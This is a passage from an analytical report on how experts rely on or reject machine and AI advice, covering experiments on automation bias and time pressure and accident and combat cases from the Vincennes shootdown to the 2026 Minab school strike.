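That partiality may be reasonable in real operations. A controller can answer questions, notice that troops have moved and say when he isn't sure. He also shares responsibility for the strike. The operational crew had worked with controllers, and "70% reliable" may have meant something different to them for a colleague than for a drone they had never used.

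Marchand and colleagues conclude that automation bias was absent, which is a stronger conclusion than their design supports. The images were deliberately uninformative and there was no right answer, so participants had no search of their own for the AI to replace. They could only decide whom to believe. A pilot who prefers a controller to a drone might still follow the drone without checking when it is his only source.

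Physicians seem to follow wrong advice whoever it comes from. In an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. The two results don't conflict, because each physician had one adviser and never had to choose between a person and a machine.

### A controller's own solution

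Air traffic control offers a purer test of aversion. Controllers have to spot when two aircraft are on course to come too close and then turn one, or change its height or speed. Usually more than one solution works, so a controller may dislike an automated solution simply because she would have chosen a different one. The MUFASA research project, described in Leonardo Times, studied whether controllers would accept advice more readily if it matched their own way of solving the conflict. The researchers called this match "strategic conformance".

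To guarantee a match between the machine's advice and the controller's own thinking, Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014), in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, recorded controllers' solutions and later presented them to the same controllers as the machine's. The controllers still rejected some of them, and unfamiliar reasoning can hardly explain why, since the solutions were their own.

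Another explanation is that controllers may not always solve the same traffic the same way. If a controller turns the northern aircraft on Monday and the southern one on Thursday, she would reject her Monday solution on Thursday no matter who proposed it. To show that the machine label caused the rejection, researchers would need to know how often controllers repeat their own solutions unprompted, or how they respond when the same solution appears to come from a colleague. And if both turns are safe and equally efficient, rejecting one does no harm, so it isn't algorithm aversion in the strict sense. It would still be a problem for anyone who hoped that users would accept an aid because it imitated them.

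Some objections to machine advice have little to do with accuracy. *Robots in the moral loop* describes a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, where participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned whether it had any moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some said this even when the robot's advice matched their own view. Better test results would not resolve this kind of objection. If part of the French crews' preference came from the same doubt, it might persist however reliable the drone became, because they too were choosing where to drop a weapon.

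### Knowing about AI

West Point's courses, like many training programmes, rest on the hope that people who understand AI will use it better. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a relevant randomised trial, although it tested physicians rather than operators. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the advice for three of the six cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice.

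So 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. Such a course could have limited effect because the lesson that language models sometimes make confident errors is a reason to be careful with all six cases. To reject the advice only in the three cases where it is wrong, a physician needs to know the medicine well enough to see the error, or at least know which kinds of case the model handles badly.

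### Knowing the aid

Experienced operators have also often used earlier aids, and that history can raise or lower their trust in a new one. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, another study of mammography, reports a senior radiologist's comment that many colleagues had had bad experiences with earlier detection software and might distrust AI as a result. Such radiologists would be well protected against a new system's wrong suggestions, but they would also reject right ones, even though the new system may not share the old software's faults.

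An aid's good record makes operators more likely to accept its wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Experienced operators have often seen the aid succeed more times than anyone else. Two captains with 10,000 hours each may therefore respond in opposite ways to the same wrong recommendation if one's airline had a good system before and the other's had a bad one. Even a short record may be enough to build trust, since Dratsch and colleagues used just ten correct suggestions to establish their invented AI's credibility.

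### Whether the expert can check

An experiment on simulated drone strikes shows how lay people behave when they have no relevant skill and no way to check. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers did not intend the task to model real targeting, but they reminded participants that errors could kill children.

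Participants' first answers were right in 72.1% of trials. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot disagreed, they abandoned about 53% of the right answers it contradicted. On the same assumption, the public abandoned roughly 35% of such answers in the aircraft task, and the cadets roughly 10%.

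The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the drone task made the robot's advice particularly hard to resist. Once the symbol had gone, participants could not check it again and had to rely on memory, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Those who kept their answer against the robot's advice had initially been more confident in it, at 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who gave way. Those who gave way were no more confident afterwards, so they seem to have followed the robot without being convinced by it, which is understandable for someone who is unsure and has been told that the robot can process images.

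Experts also have difficulty rejecting wrong AI advice when they cannot verify it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which non-specialists and junior trainees agreed more often with wrong AI output, and evidence that users defer more as the advice becomes harder to corroborate. *Augmentation or erosion?* offers a hypothesis about why this might matter for language models. A doctor can check a mark on a scan by looking at that part of the scan, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this hypothesis directly.

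If it is right, experience could protect the same captain well from one error and hardly at all from another on the same screen. Suppose her tablet recommends an airport whose runway is too short for a landing on one engine. She knows roughly what length she needs and can see the runway's length, so she can reject the advice in seconds. But her 10,000 hours of flying give her no similar figure to check against when a learned model wrongly forecasts how crowded the airport will be.

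## Do time pressure, workload and fatigue make experts lean more on AI?

A captain with ten minutes to choose an airport can look up the weather, ask how many other flights are diverting, and compare her own choice with the AI recommendation on her tablet. With one minute, she has to skip some of this. She might take the tablet's first option without checking it, in which case time pressure makes her rely on the AI more. Or she might head for the airport she already has in mind without consulting the tablet, since reading a ranked list also takes time. An emergency is therefore when a wrong recommendation is most dangerous, if captains skip the checking, or when a good one is least useful, if they skip the tablet.

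Experiments support both predictions. The most informative experiment on experts tested pathologists, who study diseased tissue. Pathologists are not expert operators, but the experiment had them do a routine part of their job with a working AI system, as few studies of pilots do.

### Ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 participants to estimate the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in images of stained tissue. Twenty-five were pathologists, two were trainees and one was a non-physician who works with pathology samples. More than half had over 15 years of experience. The estimate matters because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Pathologists usually judge by eye because counting cells takes too long.

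The participants first judged 20 images without help. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with the AI's percentage on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers had trained the AI on only one of the three image collections they used. It was highly accurate on about half of the study images and made substantial errors on the rest. These errors were not planted, but were what one would expect of a learned model on unfamiliar data.

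The count of overturned judgments treats an estimate as correct if it falls on the same side of 25% as the true percentage of tumour cells, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25%. The average error is the mean distance between the estimates and the true percentages.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
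| Correct judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's figure | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Overall, the AI reduced the average error from about 14.4 points to 12.0, a statistically significant reduction. The reduction looks larger under the countdown, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.46).

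The AI improved the estimates even though it overturned 38 correct judgments and corrected only 29 wrong ones. This happened because a judgment counts as right whenever the estimate falls on the same side of 25% as the true figure, however large the error. If the true figure is 26% and an expert moves from 27% to 24%, her error grows by only one point, but her judgment goes from right to wrong. If the true figure is 60% and she moves from 80% to 65%, her error shrinks by 15 points and her judgment stays right.

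Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure. But with only 19 cases in each condition, the true rates could differ by about four percentage points in either direction. The experiment could easily have missed a serious increase, such as one from 5% to 9%. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few cases.

They also conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe, because the average error in the overturned cases rose from 19.4 points to 27.8. This evidence is weak because the errors varied so much that two sets of 19 cases could easily differ by this amount by chance (a rough test gives p of about 0.2).

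The better evidence that hurried experts lean more on AI is the weight they gave its figure. The last two rows of the table come from a statistical model that treats the final estimate as a mixture of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. A separate measure of reliance, which runs from 0 to 1 like the weight of advice, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

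Leaning more on the AI may have been reasonable, because the countdown seems to have made the experts' own estimates worse but could not affect the AI's.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under five years to over 15. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this could protect experts from wrong advice but also lead them to underuse good advice. Only two participants had under five years of experience, so the experiment provides little evidence about beginners.

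### What might have changed anyway

The pathologists always did the unaided round first and did not repeat it. A pathologist who estimates 27% today might estimate 23% in two weeks, even without AI. If the true figure is above 25% and the AI's estimate is below 25%, the study would count that change as automation bias.

Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the line for 140 of the 560 aided judgments, and the experts had at first been right in 112 of those. (These numbers are invented.) The 38 overturned judgments would then be about a third of the 112. If experts had looked again without AI and changed 10% of their correct judgments to wrong ones, about 11 of the 38 errors would have happened anyway. At 20%, about 22 would have happened anyway, and the AI would have caused errors in about 3% of the 560 judgments rather than 7%. The 20% figure is plausible because both people and AI are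 most likely to end up on the wrong side for images close to 25%.

Some experts presumably moved from the right side of the line to the wrong side even though the AI was on the right side. The AI's advice can hardly explain those changes, so their frequency would give a rough measure of ordinary variation. Rosbach and colleagues have published the participants' answers, so anyone could count them.

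Ordinary variation also affects the measures of reliance. Suppose an expert first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 20%, and two weeks later the expert estimates 50%. She has moved away from the AI's figure, but the measure that rose to 0.54 ignores the direction of the change and would give her a score of 0.25. If the countdown made estimates more erratic, it would raise this score even if nobody paid more attention to the AI. The statistical model has a similar weakness. An erratic first estimate predicts the second poorly, so the model gives it less weight, and some of that weight can shift to the AI's figure, which also contains information about the image.

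The same caution applies to the finding that experts gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Perhaps they could tell good advice from bad, but an expert whose first estimate was far off would probably do better on a second look even without AI, and so end up closer to an AI that was right. The finding that hurried experts lean more on AI is plausible, but a group that did both rounds without AI would make it much more convincing.

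### Reading the advice and checking it

Earlier experiments on time pressure had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues, who found that people depended more on automation under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey, who found that they depended less.

Rice and colleagues had people use an aid to look for targets in a simulated drone task. People with less time followed the aid more often, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. In Rice's later work, people who had enough time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Time pressure reduced this underreliance.

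Rieger and Manzey gave participants either 4.5 or nine seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, the shorter limit harmed performance whether or not people had the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit harmed only people without the aid. Time pressure did not improve results in either experiment, and people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Even with too little time and a good aid, they did not simply defer to the aid, whereas Rice's participants had tended to.

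The disagreement is not just between two laboratories. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* reports a later experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which people looked for target letters in a task that simulated a medical search. Under time pressure, they searched less and followed the aid without checking it thoroughly.

How long the advice takes to read and to check may explain much of the difference. Someone can read "target present" in an instant but has to search the whole image to check it. When time is short, people cut back on checking first and rely more on the advice. This applied to the pathologists, who had the AI's percentage on the screen but would have had to count cells to check it properly. But if an operator has to open a menu, type a question or read a paragraph, time pressure may stop her from consulting the aid at all. If she can check the advice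 with one glance at a gauge, a shorter deadline should have little effect on her reliance.

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* reports an experiment on planning missile strikes in which people matched missiles to missions and could call on automation for help. Under time pressure they used the automation significantly more often, which suggests that it was quicker than working out the matches by hand. The way they went about solving the problem did not change significantly. A study that counts only how often people consult an aid cannot show whether they also accept its answers less critically.

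The luggage experiments fit this explanation least well. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) describes such work as time-sensitive and often supported by automated systems. The advice was presumably quick to read and slow to check, so by that reasoning time pressure should have increased reliance. Self-confidence may partly explain the mismatch. Lee and Moray, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, found that people lean on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A screener who has just looked at a bag may trust her own judgment even if she looked too briefly.

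Time pressure can also do harm without changing how much people rely on an aid overall. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people manage uninhabited vehicles and accept or reject an aid's advice within either 25 or 12 seconds. With the shorter limit, people felt a heavier workload and were less accurate in deciding which advice to take, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

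### Faulty answers in thirty seconds

*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a University of Pennsylvania study, tested time pressure with a chatbot on members of the public rather than experts. In one experiment, 485 people answered seven puzzles designed to bring an obvious wrong answer to mind. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

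For six of the seven puzzles, participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers had set it to give either the right answer or the obvious but wrong one, each with a short, confident explanation. About half of the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit.

People opened the chatbot in 49.9% of cases with a time limit, slightly less often than the 53.9% without one. Those who consulted it followed its right answers 67.4% of the time with the limit and 80.3% without it. For wrong answers, the rates were 72.3% and 74.6%. These results fit the idea that an aid that takes time to consult loses some of its influence when time is short, and they don't suggest that the limit made people more willing to accept wrong advice.

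The follow rates are hard to interpret for two reasons. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the one people tend to give on their own, so participants who consulted it and then trusted their own first thought would count as having followed it. This would happen more often under time pressure, when people have less chance to correct that thought. But participants who ran out of time gave no answer that could match the chatbot's, which may have lowered the rates in the timed group.

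People in a hurry may still be right to use an aid, because time pressure can lower their accuracy without one. On the one puzzle people attempted without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 46.9% with no time limit to 32.6% with one. The table compares these figures with the accuracy of people who used the chatbot at least twice.

| | No time limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
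| Correct when the chatbot was right (regular users) | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong (regular users) | 20.4% | 12.1% |

Correct advice from the chatbot raised accuracy by about 33 points without a time limit and about 39 points with a 30-second limit. Wrong advice lowered it by about 27 points without the limit and 21 with it. On these figures, the chatbot would improve overall accuracy if it was right more than about 44% of the time without the limit, or about 35% with it. Wrong advice does less harm to people who cannot work out the answer in 30 seconds, because they would often have been wrong anyway. The comparison is rough because the regular users chose to use the chatbot and may have been weaker at puzzles than the others.

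Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece for Stanford's student newspaper, draws a stronger conclusion from the study. The piece warns about AI in military targeting and claims that the 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that users would surrender to a faulty AI. But in the follow rates that Shaw and Nave report, the odds of following wrong advice were slightly lower with the limit. Gupta's wider worry, that a person who approves a target in seconds may not really be judging it, does not depend on this figure, but the study offers little support for the idea that a deadline makes the problem worse. An officer trained in targeting may also behave quite differently from someone solving a puzzle online.

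### Too much to do

Workload differs from time pressure. An air traffic controller with twenty aircraft on her screen may have a minute to resolve one conflict, which would be plenty if she had nothing else to do. Parasuraman and Manzey's attention account predicts that she will check her aid less. But using the aid also takes attention, which a busy controller may not have.

Pilots seem to worry more about the demands an aid makes. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) review several of their own studies in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, including interviews with professional pilots about AI in the cockpit. The pilots were more concerned about whether the AI could cope with complex situations than about whether they could see how it worked. If it could not cope, they feared it would become a burden when they were already busy. Researchers use the term "clumsy automation" for aids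 that help least when the operator most needs help.

In a follow-up study, pilots said that they would not trust an AI blindly, but also that they did not want to review every recommendation. These preferences conflict when workload is high, because a pilot who will neither accept a recommendation unchecked nor check it can only ignore it. The diversion experiment suggests that reviewing takes effort, since pilots decided no faster with a recommendation alone than with possible problems highlighted. According to Zhang and Reicherts, reviewing a recommendation takes more effort when the decision is more complex.

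They also found, in two studies with different tasks, that participants could often rely on an AI appropriately when a decision was easy but relied on it far too much when it was hard. A person who has little idea of the answer has little to compare the advice with. The effect of high workload may therefore depend on whether the emergency is familiar. A busy crew may ignore the tablet if they already know what to do, but take its first suggestion if the problem is new to them.

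### Awake for twenty hours

Overreliance can also grow with use. Zhang and Reicherts had expected this in the long, tiring sessions common in such research, but they found it even when people used the AI briefly on several occasions. Tiredness therefore cannot be the only reason people stop checking.

To study the effect of sleep loss, researchers in Berlin trained 32 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system in which valves leaked and other parts failed. An aid diagnosed each fault, and for half of the students it also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. To check a diagnosis, a student had to click on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which then showed its reading for ten seconds. Every student did one session during the day and another between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake.

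The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until near the end of the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. By then, half of the students were short of sleep. They were less complacent about the aid than the rested students and less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. With the aid, students diagnosed over 98% of faults correctly, day or night, compared with 92% to 96% without it.

The students took this extra care when they were short of sleep, but they did less well at two other jobs, recording a carbon dioxide reading every minute and clicking on an icon to confirm a communication link. They were also at more risk of doing badly when the aid was taken away and they had to diagnose faults themselves. The researchers attribute this to tired people putting their remaining effort into whatever they see as the main task. A tired air traffic controller might therefore check her aid's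 solution to a conflict with great care but miss a call from another aircraft.

This result goes against the Maltese investigators' claim that tired pilots fall back on mental shortcuts, but it does not refute it. The students knew that the researchers were interested in sleep loss and had been explicitly warned to check the aid's diagnoses. An alarm announced every fault, so the experiment did not test whether tired people notice a problem that an aid fails to report. Each student received only one wrong diagnosis, so there were just 16 chances to follow one at night and 16 by day. The students lost only one night's sleep, and their average reaction time at night was only 16 milliseconds slower, about 5%. A pilot at the end of a week of short nights may have no effort to spare for checking.

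### Hurry without danger

The participants in these experiments had nothing to fear. When the pathologists' countdown ran out, the screen limited what they could do, and they went on to the next image. Rosbach and colleagues note that the time pressure was also artificial, because pathologists are usually rushed by having too many cases, not by a countdown on each one. Their task also lacked the immediate life-or-death consequences of some other medical work.

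Fear could affect reliance on AI in ways that time pressure does not. A badly startled captain might not take in a recommendation at all, or she might follow it because it is the only plan she has. Research by Gino and colleagues, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, suggests that anxious people seek and use more advice. This makes the second possibility somewhat more likely, although ordinary anxiety is very different from fear in a burning aircraft.

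Experiments that combine experts, a real AI system and acute stress are rare. Rosbach and colleagues say that studies of how medical experts use AI are scarce even without stress. Experts are hard to recruit, and the Berlin students needed hours of training before they could stand in for experts in a much simpler task. Researchers also cannot put pilots in real danger to test whether they follow advice from a tablet.

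Experiments could come closer to real stress than they have so far. Chen and colleagues startled professional pilots in a simulator. A similar experiment could add a machine-learning aid that is sometimes wrong, and startle some pilots while giving others less time, to separate the effects of fear and hurry. Each condition would need a comparison group without the aid. Even then, the pilots would know that their mistakes would have no serious consequences.

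## What do accidents and combat operations show?

Accidents and combat operations expose operators to real danger, which experiments do not. In some cases, the crew had an aid that gave correct or incorrect information about the most important fact, and investigators have reconstructed several of these cases almost to the second. It helps to sort them by whether the aid was right and whether the operators acted on its output.

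| | Operators acted on it | Operators did not act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | Cargo crew over Überlingen (2002) | Airliner crew over Überlingen (2002); USS Vincennes (1988), with correct data but no recommendation; Air France 447 (2009), stall warning |
| Machine wrong | Patriot battery and a British Tornado (2003); possibly Air France 447, flight director | No well-known case |

The last cell is empty because a crew that rejects wrong advice usually has no accident. There may be thousands of such cases, but nobody investigates them. All the machines in the table followed rules that engineers had written, and none used a learned model.

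### A climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. The cruiser's crew mistook the Airbus for an attacking F-14 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

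The investigators replayed data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracking with weapons control. The tapes showed that the airliner had climbed steadily inside its assigned airway since take-off, sending a civilian transponder code. Yet crew members reported that it was descending and had sent a military code. When the ship fired its missiles, the airliner was at about 12,000 feet and climbing, while one report in the control room put it at 7,800 feet and descending.

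The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had left his equipment pointed at the airfield while the airliner flew away from it, so he may have picked up a fighter on the ground. A crew member also looked in the airline timetable for the flight, which had left 27 minutes late, and missed it. The investigators concluded that the crew then unconsciously fitted what they saw to the attack they were expecting. They called this "scenario fulfillment", which closely resembles confirmation bias.

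The Navy's findings support the claim that the crew misread or never consulted correct data from Aegis. The system measured the aircraft's position, height and speed and received its code, but it did not report that the aircraft was an airliner. A person had to draw that conclusion, because the code and the steady climb fitted an airliner but military aircraft can send that type of code too. The label on the track, "unknown, assumed enemy", came from the crew's own procedures. Researchers sometimes present the shootdown as algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?*, the paper on West Point cadets, states that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output, which is a stronger claim than the Navy's findings support.

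The crew had trouble partly because the altitude was hard to read. They had not rejected a verdict from the machine, so more trust in it might not have helped. The large screens in the control room showed where each aircraft was but not how high. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read a number from a small separate display and compare it with an earlier one, in the middle of a gun battle. According to some later analyses, the system had also changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a distant aircraft that was descending. If so, an officer who called up the old number got an accurate reading of the distant aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

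### One minute to identify a missile

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In the first case, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew checked for a friendly transponder signal and received none. They had about a minute to decide, believed the missile was heading for them, and fired.

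The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such a missile were too broad, so an aircraft on an ordinary flight path could meet them. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery lacked some of the codes it needed, and much of its communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew depended on a neighbouring battery for contact with headquarters. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado based on its flight path.

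This is the clearest case of experts acting on a machine's false output, but it less clearly shows automation bias, because the crew did look for contrary evidence and the missing signal seemed to confirm the threat. They had a minute to decide, and the missile would kill them if it was real, so firing may have looked like the safer choice.

The Patriot crews had little sense of how unlikely a real missile was. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, compared about 41,000 coalition sorties with the nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. If only one sortie in 4,500 had produced a false missile track, there would have been about as many false tracks as real ones. A crew can't work this out in a minute, but the people who wrote the firing rules could have done it before the war.

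The second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, may have happened differently. The computer had produced a false track of a ballistic missile. By some later accounts, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" while still unsure whether the track was real, not realising that in automatic mode this would make them fire. In that version, the crew misunderstood how much authority the machine had at that moment, and nobody had accepted its classification.

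### Climb or descend

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system in which the two aircraft's computers exchange data and instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The German investigators' report describes the sequence of events.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
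|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the airliner to descend |
| 36 | TCAS commands the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the airliner |
| 13 | The cargo crew reports by radio that it is descending on a TCAS command |
| 8 | TCAS commands the airliner to climb faster |

The airliner's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, was commanding a climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The cargo crew followed their own TCAS command and also descended. The two aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

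TCAS gave both crews correct commands, but those commands work only if neither crew does the opposite. The cargo crew followed its command and still died. The controller could not see the TCAS commands. He was working alone at two workstations, his main telephone lines were out of service, and part of his conflict-warning system was switched off for maintenance. He did not take in the cargo crew's radio call.

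The airliner crew followed the controller's instruction to descend over a better one from TCAS. Aversion to the machine may explain this, but plan continuation may also have played a part, because they had already started down when the TCAS instruction to climb came. The controller then urgently repeated his instruction. The crew had some official grounds for obeying him, since the airliner's manual treated air traffic control as the main protection against collision and the investigators found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew had also not practised with TCAS in a simulator. The investigators still listed the manoeuvre against TCAS among the immediate causes, along with the controller's late response.

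The same conflict had already arisen over Japan in January 2001. A Japan Airlines captain followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was commanding a climb. He avoided another airliner only by diving when he saw it, and about 100 people were injured. After Überlingen, international rules made clear that pilots should follow TCAS over a controller.

### Guidance that came and went

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had about four minutes and 20 seconds between losing the autopilot and hitting the Atlantic. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings were wrong for less than a minute. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. It kept falling with its nose high until impact, and all 228 people on board died.

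The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, attributed the crew's first reactions partly to surprise. The crew had not trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude and never identified the stall, which would have been difficult to recognize from what they saw and heard. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that shows the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared when the speed readings differed and came back when the readings seemed to match. The BEA reconstructed the display and found that the bars at times directed the pilot to raise the nose. The pilot may have followed them, but the investigators could not establish whether he did.

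A correct stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and nobody mentioned it. Later, when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computer rejected its data as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading rose and the warning started again, and pulling back could stop it.

The recordings fit several explanations, so the case can't be attributed to a single bias. If the pilot followed the bars, he relied too much on one aid and ignored a correct warning from another. Attentional narrowing or a mistaken belief that the aircraft was flying too fast could explain why he missed the warning. Or he may have heard it but stopped believing it after the aircraft's other indications failed.

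### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is much larger than any of these aids and supports hundreds of people at once. It began with Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone footage with machine learning. Google was an early partner but left after protests by its staff, and the data company Palantir took over.

Maven now combines over 150 data sources on one map. Staff can use it to choose targets, rank them and match them with weapons. It also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says the models are used to scan and summarise documents, while a commentary in War on the Rocks says Maven and the models together help generate and prioritise targets.

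Reporters agree that the US military used Maven heavily against Iran in 2026. In Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, says every US combatant command uses it. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The administration's count reached 11,000 in about a month, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*.

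It is harder to say how much work Maven replaced. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a finding that twenty people in an Army corps using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a stronger claim on Bloomberg television. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the Iraq war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. Even working twelve hours a day without a break, that person would have had about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his product, but if his figure is roughly right, the person had little time to question an entry in a database.

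### The school at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Other counts are higher, including one of at least 168 in Military Times, which cites UN and Iranian officials.

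The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and the US targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images show that walls and entrances separated it from the base by about 2017, and that by 2018 it had painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times report that the targeting staff used imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school.

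Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg anonymously that staff then fed the site into Maven with many others, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in earlier wars, and Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which conducted the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. The officials did not know why those staff expected this.

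If that account is right, some of the staff made an omission error on a large scale by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that after the strike the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. This suggests that the earlier version did not do this, or did it less well, and that the staff were relying on a check that nobody was making.

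A CNN report suggests a different problem. According to Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story. But if the warnings existed and covered Minab, people overrode correct machine warnings. Both accounts could be true of different people and different software. The remedies would be nearly opposite, since staff who expect too much of a system need to know its limits, while commanders who dismiss its warnings need a reason to heed them.

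### Bad data or too little time?

Albergotti, writing for Semafor in March, blamed human intelligence work. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told him that the compound was a deliberate target, meaning one analysts select in advance, and that it had probably been on a list compiled over decades. People had failed to notice changes in the satellite images or to add information about the school that an internet search would have found to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because software can compare images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

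Bad data and a failed review were enough to cause a mistaken strike in 1999, long before Maven. US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had wrongly identified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency, and the military's databases did not show that the embassy had moved there.

Critics think AI-supported targeting moves too fast for human approval to mean much. Anna Mysyshyn, an AI governance researcher, told a congressional human rights commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reports. She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time to stop it. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that a faster process makes it hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike. Both were speaking about military AI in general, and neither offered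 evidence on how long anyone spent reviewing the school.

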